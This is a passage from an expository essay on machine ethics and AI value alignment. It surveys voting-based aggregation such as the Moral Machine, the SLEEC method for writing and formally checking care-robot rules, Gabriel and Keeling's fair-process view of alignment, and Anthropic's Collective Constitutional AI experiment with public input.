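If the program counts plus signs, allowing the post beats censoring it by two to one. If it uses only the most decisive feature of each option, taken to be the lost history for censoring and the naked child for allowing, both options get a minus.

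The assessment stage determines which options are permissible. If an option needs at least two plus signs, allowing the post is the only permissible option. If a single minus sign rules an option out, neither option is permissible. In the decision stage, the program picks one of the permissible options. If there are none, it might choose the least objectionable option or ask a human.

At each stage the program may have to aggregate, which means combining several things into one result. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines moral considerations, such as a child's dignity and the public's knowledge of history, or the welfare of different people. Uncertainty aggregation combines judgements across different possible facts, or across moral theories when nobody knows which is correct, usually by calculating an expected value. Social aggregation combines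 the views of different people, as a vote does.

Engineers turn to social aggregation because they don't know how to do the other two. If nobody can say how to weigh dignity against history, engineers can at least ask the public whether to censor the photograph. But Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to decide who has a say, how to find out and represent what they think, and which rule combines their views. Each of these decisions can change the outcome.

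The Moral Machine system models every voter as adding up weighted features, a form of value aggregation that the engineers chose. A voter can't express the belief that a car must never swerve into a bystander, however many lives that would save, because in a sum, enough deaths on the other side will always outweigh the bystander's. The dilemmas also leave out degrees of injury and treat every death as certain, so the system avoids uncertainty aggregation. Visitors could weigh gender and profession, whereas Leben would keep occupation out of the calculation. The voters were all human, although the dilemmas also included dogs and cats as possible victims.

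The central idea is older than this paper. Seth Baum argued in 2020 that anyone who bases a machine's ethics on society's views must first decide whose views count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Kevin Baum and Slavkovik credit Seth Baum for arguing that social choice relocates moral decisions. They add an outline of the stages and separate social aggregation from the other two kinds.

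An engineer can't avoid the problem by finding a perfect rule, either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest conditions. The group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should dictate the result.

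Even a condition that sounds harmless can be controversial. Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem requires anonymity, which means counting everyone's vote equally, but in a hospital a doctor's judgement may deserve extra weight. Some decisions perhaps shouldn't go to a vote at all. Baum and Slavkovik think that if someone objects to nudity and wants their own phone to block such pictures, overruling them because other users don't mind would violate their autonomy.

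### The case for voting anyway

Supporters of social choice can accept most of this and still prefer a vote. Baum and Slavkovik name Vincent Conitzer and colleagues as opponents on this question. Conitzer's group wants social choice theory to guide how AI systems handle conflicting human feedback, and discusses which properties a good rule should have. One is that people shouldn't gain by lying about their preferences, and another is that adding a near copy of an option shouldn't change the result.

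Discussing properties like these makes the moral commitments explicit, so people can contest them. Feffer and colleagues could prove what averaging does to a minority only because Noothigattu and colleagues had published the formula. A critic has much less to examine when a robot relies on an engineer's unexplained judgement.

A vote may also be more widely acceptable than one engineer's list of principles. People who disagree about whether a car should protect its passengers may still agree that everyone's opinion should count. Conitzer and colleagues suggested in an earlier paper that combining many people's views could produce better morals than any individual has, because personal mistakes cancel out. That is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but combining views would not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

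Noothigattu and colleagues want to add ethical and legal principles to their voting-based system over time, and to use the vote only when these principles don't give an answer. For example, a government could forbid self-driving cars to consider gender, and the cars would then decide using the weights the public gives to other factors.

Baum and Slavkovik are fairly close to this position. They don't reject social aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions, allow scrutiny and stay open to revision. They complain that current methods often hide the assumptions inside learned models. Evidence that people change their minds is another reason to allow revision, since a car might stay on the road for fifteen years using weights based on answers people gave in one afternoon.

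The acceptability of a vote must also depend on whether people knew they were voting. Visitors to the Moral Machine were answering questions for a study of moral opinion, so it would be odd to tell the family of someone killed by a car that the public had decided the matter. This will matter more if the method spreads. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the same work, mentions kidney exchanges, help for judges and, more controversially, governments that use AI to improve their legitimacy.

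A smaller project in Pittsburgh avoids much of this difficulty. Some of the Moral Machine researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that decides which of several hundred organisations should receive each donation of food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and would see where the food went. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

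## Turning broad principles into rules for a care robot

Beverley Townsend and colleagues published the SLEEC ("social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural") method in 2022. In this method, people with different kinds of expertise talk to one another and write a robot's rules themselves, whereas at 412 Food Rescue, people compared pairs of options and a formula combined their answers.

Turning broad principles into rules is meant to close a gap between guidelines and engineering. UNESCO and other bodies have published many high-level principles for AI. But as Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, an engineer can learn very little from a principle such as "protect privacy" about what a particular robot should do.

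### From privacy to a rule about curtains

Townsend's group worked through the example of a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The robot has arms, cameras and a voice. It can also open and close the curtains and call a human support team.

The people writing the rules first choose the principles that matter for this robot. They can start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven basic duties, which includes keeping promises and not harming others, and add laws, professional codes and cultural customs. They don't rank the principles in advance, because the importance of each depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, the principles include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

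Next, roboticists list what the robot can do, and the group links each ability to the principles it could serve or threaten. Since a robot can't detect "autonomy", the group picks a proxy for it, such as whether the user has consented or given an instruction. The robot's abilities limit the rules, because a rule about distress is useless if the robot can't recognise distress. Abilities also create moral problems. For example, detecting motion with a camera threatens privacy much more than detecting it with infrared.

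The group uses these links to draft simple rules. For example, voice recognition lets the user give instructions, and following them respects her autonomy, so one draft rule is that the robot opens the curtains when she asks.

The group then looks for ways the draft could cause harm. If the user is undressed, people outside might see her. Autonomy now conflicts with privacy, and the group decides that privacy matters more in this situation and adds an "unless" clause. It then examines the new rule in the same way and finds that a user might become very upset if her robot refuses to obey her in her own bedroom, so it adds a second "unless" clause.

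| Version | What the robot does when the user asks it to open the curtains | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| First | Opens them | |
| Second | Opens them, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why | Privacy |
| Third | As in the second version, but if she is undressed and highly distressed, it opens them | Preventing psychological harm |

Philosophers call such a rule defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception applies. Powers wanted a Kantian machine to use nonmonotonic logic so that it could handle such rules. This form is convenient for a group because members can add an exception without rewriting the rest of the rule.

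The third version is still open to question because it doesn't mention the cause of the distress. If the user is crying about a phone call, the robot will expose her to the street. Another round of discussion might reveal this problem and lead to a third exception.

### Who takes part and when they stop

The method calls for a broad group that might include users, carers, health workers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and community leaders. Townsend and colleagues don't think anyone can list every exception to a rule, so the group stops when it judges that another round is unlikely to improve the rules.

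They also don't expect discussion to resolve every conflict, and warn that it may reveal deeper disagreements. In their view, a result is legitimate because the group reached it through an open and inclusive process, even if some members still disagree. When the group can't agree, it should identify the disagreement and work out a policy for proceeding. This is the least developed part of the method. Calinescu and colleagues still list as open problems ways of negotiating such disputes and formal criteria for stopping.

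They also allow the group to abandon the robot, an option that a vote rarely offers. They consider cancelling the project a positive outcome if the group can't find a stable combination of abilities and rules, or if the robot would no longer be useful once it obeyed the rules.

Real projects may involve far fewer people than the method recommends. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals at a rehabilitation centre. They then interviewed four experts, all academics who had published on SLEEC, but no patients or nurses.

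Even this small group disagreed about one rule, which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought the rule protected autonomy, while a third thought it only reflected a legal requirement. The team sided with the third. This changed only the rule's documentation, but it shows that the people running the process can make the final decision.

### Checking the rules by computer

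Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere have since developed a formal language for SLEEC rules that stays close to ordinary English. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional time limits and "unless" clauses. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its draft rules are, in plain words:

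- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree to it, in which case don't call for four minutes.

Automatic checks found two problems with these rules. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds half a minute later. The first rule requires a call within two minutes, and the second forbids one, so the robot can't obey both. The other problem is that the second rule would stop the robot from calling for help when someone is unconscious, because that person can't agree to the call.

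Calinescu and colleagues solve the first problem by shortening the ban to one minute, so that it ends before the deadline for responding to the smoke alarm. They solve the second by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new way to check this, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

I think shortening the ban is the wrong way to remove the conflict. Someone who falls, is fully conscious and doesn't want help is now protected from an unwanted call for only one minute, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and kept the longer ban in all other cases. The program can detect that two rules conflict, but people still have to decide which one should take priority.

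*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of such checks. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, ranging from the dressing robot to a system for treating tree diseases. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the program, which analysed each set in less than a minute.

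| Problem | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot can't obey all its rules | 20 |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Gap | The rules allow something the group considers harmful | 38 |

Each conflict arose only in narrow circumstances, which helps explain why reviewers had missed them. The dressing robot's 31 rules contained 39 "unless" clauses, and few people could keep track of how they all interact. The results are good evidence that computer checks find real mistakes, but weaker evidence that outsiders would find the program easy to use, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they hadn't developed the program.

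The program finds a gap only if somebody first describes the harmful behaviour. It then searches for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys every rule and the harm still happens. The group has to judge whether the result is harmful. In one case, its members debated whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health, a question that a logic program can't settle.

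A different tool compares a robot's design with its rules. In one hypothetical design, ALMI finished fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The tool produced a timeline in which the call for help came too late, so the engineers would know what to change.

### What language models do

The checking programs, like Jiminy, treat the names of actions as labels without meaning. If one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning, the program detects no conflict.

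A language model can suggest some of these missing connections. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked a model which of a system's actions and conditions were related, for instance because two actions can't happen at once. It suggested 103 relations for the same nine systems, and the non-technical participants judged 53 of them correct. Adding those 53 revealed six more conflicts and seven more redundancies. A model that is right about half the time can still be useful because people review its suggestions before the program uses them. The review took 4 to 30 minutes per system.

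The same paper compares two pairs of people who wrote rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. A lawyer and a doctor followed the staged method but checked the rules by hand. They produced 57 rules, in which the program later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist used the program while writing and finished with 26 rules and no conflicts. The checking at least doubled the time needed. With only two people in each group, some of the difference may come from who they were.

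More recent tools mostly make the results easier to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain in plain English why two rules are inconsistent. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an improved interface for writing and correcting rules. Four people from different disciplines tried the interface. In all this work, people still write the rules, and the language models suggest relations or explain mistakes.

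### Enforcing the rules on a robot

Once the rules are ready, a separate program can enforce them while the robot works. In the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built, this program receives information from the robot's sensors, works out which rules apply, and sends the robot any action they require. That action overrides the robot's planned action.

The program selected the correct action in all 750 random combinations of conditions tested for the rehabilitation robot. The whole process added an average of 76 milliseconds. One rule was also demonstrated on ARI, a humanoid robot.

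The demonstrated rule is about a patient who has stopped exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen what she would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

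In this program, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones also hold. So if a patient hurts her knee on the last repetition, the robot still shows her the next exercise a minute later, because she did as many repetitions as expected. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and say the robot's main software should deal with severe physical problems. But a patient or nurse who read the rule would probably expect any injury to stop the session.

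In the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, by contrast, any one exception that holds is enough to replace the default action, so the robot wouldn't show the injured patient another exercise. The same English sentence can therefore produce different behaviour depending on which group's software runs it. The 750 tests couldn't reveal this problem because De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the correct answers using the same interpretation that the program uses.

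Vague words are also hard to turn into rules. The rehabilitation robot treats a room as "too warm" at 26 °C, so a tenth of a degree can change what it does. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This would suit words such as "warm" and "distressed", although somebody would still have to decide how warm or how distressed is enough for the robot to act.

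### When no rule fits

SLEEC combines procedural and principle-based ethics. The robot follows fixed rules, as Winfield's robots and EthEl do, and the people who write those rules follow the procedure. They write each exception themselves, whereas the Andersons had a program infer a principle from experts' verdicts. Some steps in the procedure, such as consulting the people affected and re-examining a rule after every change, fit Herstein and Malcai's definition of a procedural norm. But the writers also start from a list of principles, so some of the moral content comes from those principles.

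A group could follow every stage of the discussion and still approve the rule that left an unconscious person without help. In Rawls's terms, this makes the discussion more like a trial, which can reach the wrong verdict even when it is properly conducted, than a lottery, where any result of a fair draw is fair.

A greater difficulty is that the group isn't there when something unexpected happens. Suppose the user is fully dressed and asks the robot to open the curtains, but her husband is changing in the same room. The rule mentions only the user, so the robot opens the curtains. The checking program would have found this gap only if someone had thought to list the husband's privacy as a concern.

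The robot also cannot detect when a situation falls outside its rules. De Sanctis and colleagues define an ethically acceptable state as one in which no rule is triggered, provided that the rules are complete. If they are incomplete, the robot may be doing something unacceptable even though no rule is triggered. The enforcement program cannot distinguish this from an acceptable state, so the robot carries on with its task.

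People can correct the rules afterwards. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their system so that engineers can load new rules while the robot is running, which is much easier than retraining it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the correction comes too late for the husband. Calinescu and colleagues want robots that can adapt to users and situations their designers didn't know about, but consider this unsolved, partly because an adaptation could invalidate what engineers had proved. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into classical logic, concludes that the whole system still needs a thorough ethical review.

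A human carer who knew why the curtains should stay closed would probably keep them closed for the husband too. De Sanctis and colleagues record which principles each part of a rule serves and which it sacrifices, but the robot's control program receives only the conditions and the actions.

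## Choosing the values of general AI models by a fair process

The group that wrote rules for the dressing robot had one machine and a short list of tasks in mind. A general AI model can explain a tax form to one person, argue about abortion with another and plan a robot's next action for a third. Its users disagree about religion, free speech and much else, but the company that trains the model gives it much the same values for all of them.

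In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) suggests that an AI system becomes harder to align with people's values as it becomes more general, as people use it in more settings, and as it affects a more diverse group of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an easy case because its goal is precise and relatively few people have a direct stake in it. A chatbot for the general public is close to the hardest case.

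### Gabriel's three routes

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, divides the problem into the engineering question of how to build values into a machine and the question of which values those should be. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) concentrates on the second.

A model that followed instructions literally could give users what they asked for but didn't want, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A model that followed the user's real intentions would avoid this, but it would also help a user who intended harm. Following preferences isn't much safer, since some are malicious, and people who have lived in poverty often come to hope for less. Serving a person's interests isn't enough either, because stealing may be in their interest. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow principles, which can leave people free to direct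 a machine while limiting what it may do to others.

Gabriel thinks that even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looks for principles that people can endorse despite their disagreement, and suggests three ways to find them.

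One approach is to look for an "overlapping consensus", Rawls's term for agreement on a principle among people who accept it for different reasons. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, which some people support because they believe life is sacred and others because they think rights have reduced suffering. But the rights with the widest support, such as freedom from violence, don't settle most of the decisions a chatbot makes. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the organisations behind the guidelines disagreed about what those principles meant, and few were from Africa or from South and Central America.

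Another way is to choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, which would hide people's moral beliefs as well as their place in society. Gabriel expects that people behind it would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested a version of this on 2,508 participants. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that favour the worst-off, and to endorse that choice on reflection. The reason was a greater concern for fairness, rather than political views or attitudes to risk. This gives some support to a rule like Leben's, but not to his explanation that self-interested people would avoid risk.

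The last way is social choice. Gabriel doubts that a formula for adding up preferences will work, and is more hopeful about voting combined with discussion. A vote can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, whereas reasoning about a veil of ignorance can only show that they would have reason to endorse it.

Gabriel calls this a principle-based approach, although each of the three routes is a procedure for arriving at principles. The label fits the machine, which would follow principles at run time, but the people choosing those principles at design time would follow a procedure. There can be more layers, since the procedure itself starts from the principle that people are free and equal, and it might produce a procedural norm for the model, such as "ask both parties before you settle a dispute between them".

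### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel later developed the idea with Geoff Keeling, the critic of Leben's crash rule, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two common answers to what a model should do, which are that it should do what the user intends and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic still used the second formula for its Claude 4 models, according to *SpecEval* (2025).

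Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter that contains no false sentences but will frighten a tenant into leaving before her lease ends. If the chatbot's only task is to do what the landlord intends, it should write the most frightening letter it can. If it must instead be helpful, honest and harmless, it has a reason to hesitate. But the letter would help the landlord and harm the tenant, and those three words don't settle which matters more, or whether a letter can be dishonest when every sentence in it is true.

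Gabriel and Keeling object first that both answers are incomplete in this way. They also object that both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify the model's behavior to the people it affects. A developer could tell the tenant that customers like helpful chatbots, but that gives her no reason to accept the letter.

Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

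1. An AI system affects people other than its user, and they too have claims on how it behaves.
2. Its operation therefore has to be justified to all of them.
3. They hold different beliefs about value, so a justification that depends on one moral outlook will fail for many of them.
4. If a process treats everyone's claims fairly, the resulting principles can be justified even to people who would have preferred others.
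5. AI systems should therefore follow the principles that such a process produces.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Someone who loses a fair vote may accept the result without agreeing with it, but only if they already accept that voting was a suitable way to decide.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) explains that Gabriel and Keeling treat alignment as an arrangement between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They then examine each pair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same four parties and describes an assistant as misaligned when it favours one of them at another's expense. The landlord's letter favours the user at society's expense. A chatbot that steered people towards its developer's other products would favour the developer over the user, even if everything it told them was accurate.

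The 2024 work still calls "helpful, honest and harmless" a useful starting point. This seems fair, because the tenant would be safer with a chatbot trained towards those three goals than with one trained only to obey. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, also find shortcomings in the three goals when developers pursue them by training models on feedback from humans or other models.

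A fair process must also deal with claims of different strength. The tenant could lose her home, while the landlord only wants a higher rent. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It argues for some randomness in automated decisions. A weighted lottery would give the stronger claim a better chance without ignoring the weaker one. But somebody first has to judge how strong each claim is, as with the home robot's draw.

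### A constitution by a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, tried to give the public a say in a model's principles. CIP had been running "Alignment Assemblies" to find out how collective input could shape AI. It chose to work with Anthropic because Anthropic already trained its models on written principles, and in theory the public could write those principles instead of the company.

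In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, the participants knew what their votes were for, because the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (reproduced in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

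The researchers used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. They supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

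To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis's software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received the score

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

which multiplies the two groups' probabilities of agreeing. Suppose, with invented figures, that group A contains 80% of the participants:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | GAC |
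|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 60% | 90% | 0.59 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first statement is more popular overall, but the second has the higher score. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have entered the constitution. This method protects a minority much better than the averaging in the Moral Machine system. However, it also excluded the statements that most divided the two groups, so the constitution contained little guidance on the questions where a fair way of settling disagreement would be most useful.

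The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution partly because they thought a document of similar length was more likely to work well in training. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained two models using Constitutional AI, in which a model revises and compares answers according to written principles, and the comparisons guide its further training. One model used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's, but the training was otherwise the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and tended to describe what a model should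 do rather than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The scores in the last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response. They work like chess ratings and have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The gap in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and at that size raters would prefer Anthropic's version only about 53% of the time.

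The clearest difference was in social bias. One test uses questions that don't give enough information to answer them, to see whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and religion, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it also explained at length why scientists say the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

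The public model's answers to political survey questions matched American opinion less well than the other model's, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give opinions. That seems consistent with the constitution, because the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their views.

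These results show that the public can write principles that produce a usable model. It is less certain whether the model followed those principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this. They also describe their sample as small, and it included only people in the United States.

### Discussion between affected groups

Habermas would have wanted participants on Polis to answer each other's arguments, but they could only vote on each other's statements. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts his demand for actual discussion with a "soft" version by Levine and colleagues, in which developers anticipate the objections affected people would raise. The paper also reports that language models still simulate such discussions poorly when the ethical question is contested.

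A proposal called robotic governance applied Habermas's demand to robots. It came out of a doctoral project at the Technical University of Munich and drew on German research in discourse ethics. Scientists, politicians, religious groups, companies, trade unions and the wider public would hold discussions until they reached a consensus on how people should develop, sell and use robots. They would record it in a Robot Manifesto, which companies would follow voluntarily. Supporters expected public pressure to make companies comply, because a company that hid violations would eventually lose more than one that behaved well, as has happened with child labour.

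The proposal led to a foundation, a series of interviews, and panels and keynote speeches at robotics conferences in 2015 and 2016. It doesn't appear to have produced a finished manifesto that manufacturers follow. Consensus among unions, churches and robot makers is very hard to reach, and Habermas's principle sets no deadline for it. Companies could also have ignored a result they disliked, at least until their customers found out.

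### Who sets the values in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a few developers set most of their models' values, with little opportunity for public input. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes experiments in democratic methods that the company funded that year.

The leading developers still write the main documents themselves. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, which includes a ranking of whose instructions a model should prioritize. Google DeepMind's researchers drafted their robot constitutions with the help of AI models. Anthropic added only one of the 95 ideas from the public exercise, a principle about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

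*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds that, with few exceptions, current methods allow no meaningful public participation. The two exceptions it names are the work of Huang and colleagues and a 2025 project by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI. It compares current methods unfavourably with lawmaking, in which people can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries.

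Publishing the documents makes some outside checks possible. *SpecEval* used one model to write test questions for each statement in a developer's specification, collected answers from the developer's model, and used another model to judge whether those answers complied. Such an audit can show that a company's model breaks the company's rules, but not that the company was entitled to write those rules.

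Pope Leo XIV objected to private control of AI models' values in a 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In Umbrello's summary, aligning AI with privately chosen values is not enough, however well a company does it, because the values are chosen without public deliberation. Umbrello argues that papers from Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic independently support this conclusion.

### From agreed principles to a model's behaviour

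LaCroix argues that a fair process can't solve the alignment problem alone, because disagreement between people is only one of its causes. Another is that a program optimizes a measurable substitute for what people want. After a fair public debate, a city might agree that software should help the police reduce crime. If engineers train the software on arrest records, it will send officers to the places where they already make most of their arrests, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. A third cause is that people may know too little about what a system is doing to correct it.

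Even a well-written principle has to be interpreted. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the cases used to train models. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that freedom of expression consistently ranked below operational guidelines such as "be helpful" when principles conflicted. A public vote for both principles would not have settled that ranking, and few voters would have known that the principles needed to be ranked.

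Gabriel and Keeling could reply that they are describing what alignment should aim for, and that failing to achieve an aim doesn't show it was the wrong one. LaCroix largely accepts this and treats fair processes as useful for dealing with conflicts over authority. The objection is a bigger problem for a developer who holds one public vote and then claims that its model has the public's values. To support that claim, the developer would also need to let people examine how the model applies the principles.

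### Consultation after the main decisions

According to earlier research cited in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026), participation becomes tokenistic when it comes after the core decisions. By the time the thousand Americans voted, Anthropic had already decided to build a chatbot and how to train it. The researchers also chose the starting statements, the length of the constitution and what counted as irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was sensible in 2023, but the question raised by Jiminy's smart speaker now also applies to models that can send emails, and the thousand Americans never voted on it.

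Mushkani describes a similar loss in a two-year project on images of public spaces. People from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between images and used majority voting to turn them into pairs of better and worse images for training. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but they often judged two images equal. This might mean that the images were equally good, that they showed too little, or that people disagreed about what safety looks like. Forcing people to choose one image hides which of these reasons applies.

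Some simplification is unavoidable, and Mushkani considers it acceptable if developers document it, keep a record of dissent, and let affected people appeal or demand changes. Huang and colleagues did part of this by publishing their data and listing their decisions, but participants had no power to change those decisions.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to justify a model's answers to controversial moral questions or make them politically legitimate. They would rather treat AI like a public health official. Nobody votes on each of the official's decisions, but elected bodies oversee the office, and the official can give reasons that people can challenge. This requires less of the public than a vote on a constitution but more of the machine, which must give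 the reasons that actually determined its decision.

### People who reject the process

Leaving moral questions to experts, which some people prefer to a vote, is difficult because experts disagree about which moral theory is correct and there is no agreed way to identify a moral expert. Anyone who had to live with the experts' choice could reasonably ask why these experts were in charge.

Taylor's believer, who thinks the victory of the true faith matters more than fair discussion, is harder to answer. An overlapping consensus lets religious people support a principle for religious reasons, but not if their faith forbids the compromise. Gabriel's argument is for people who already accept that everyone is free and equal. He can say that imposing one doctrine through a powerful technology would be a form of domination, but the believer may not object if the doctrine is the true one.

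People who want a fair process may still disagree about its form. Gabriel asks whether votes on AI should belong to individuals or to states, and acknowledges that using one process to choose another could go on forever. He answers that no voting system is perfect, but people can compare the available ones and improve them. This is reasonable as long as the comparison includes leaving the decision to a company, which its defenders also have to justify.

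Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to current opinion, because past majorities accepted serious injustices and present ones may be doing the same. One safeguard is to repeat the process as people's views change. The method that Huang and colleagues describe ends once they have trained and tested the model, with no later round in which the thousand participants could revise their rules.
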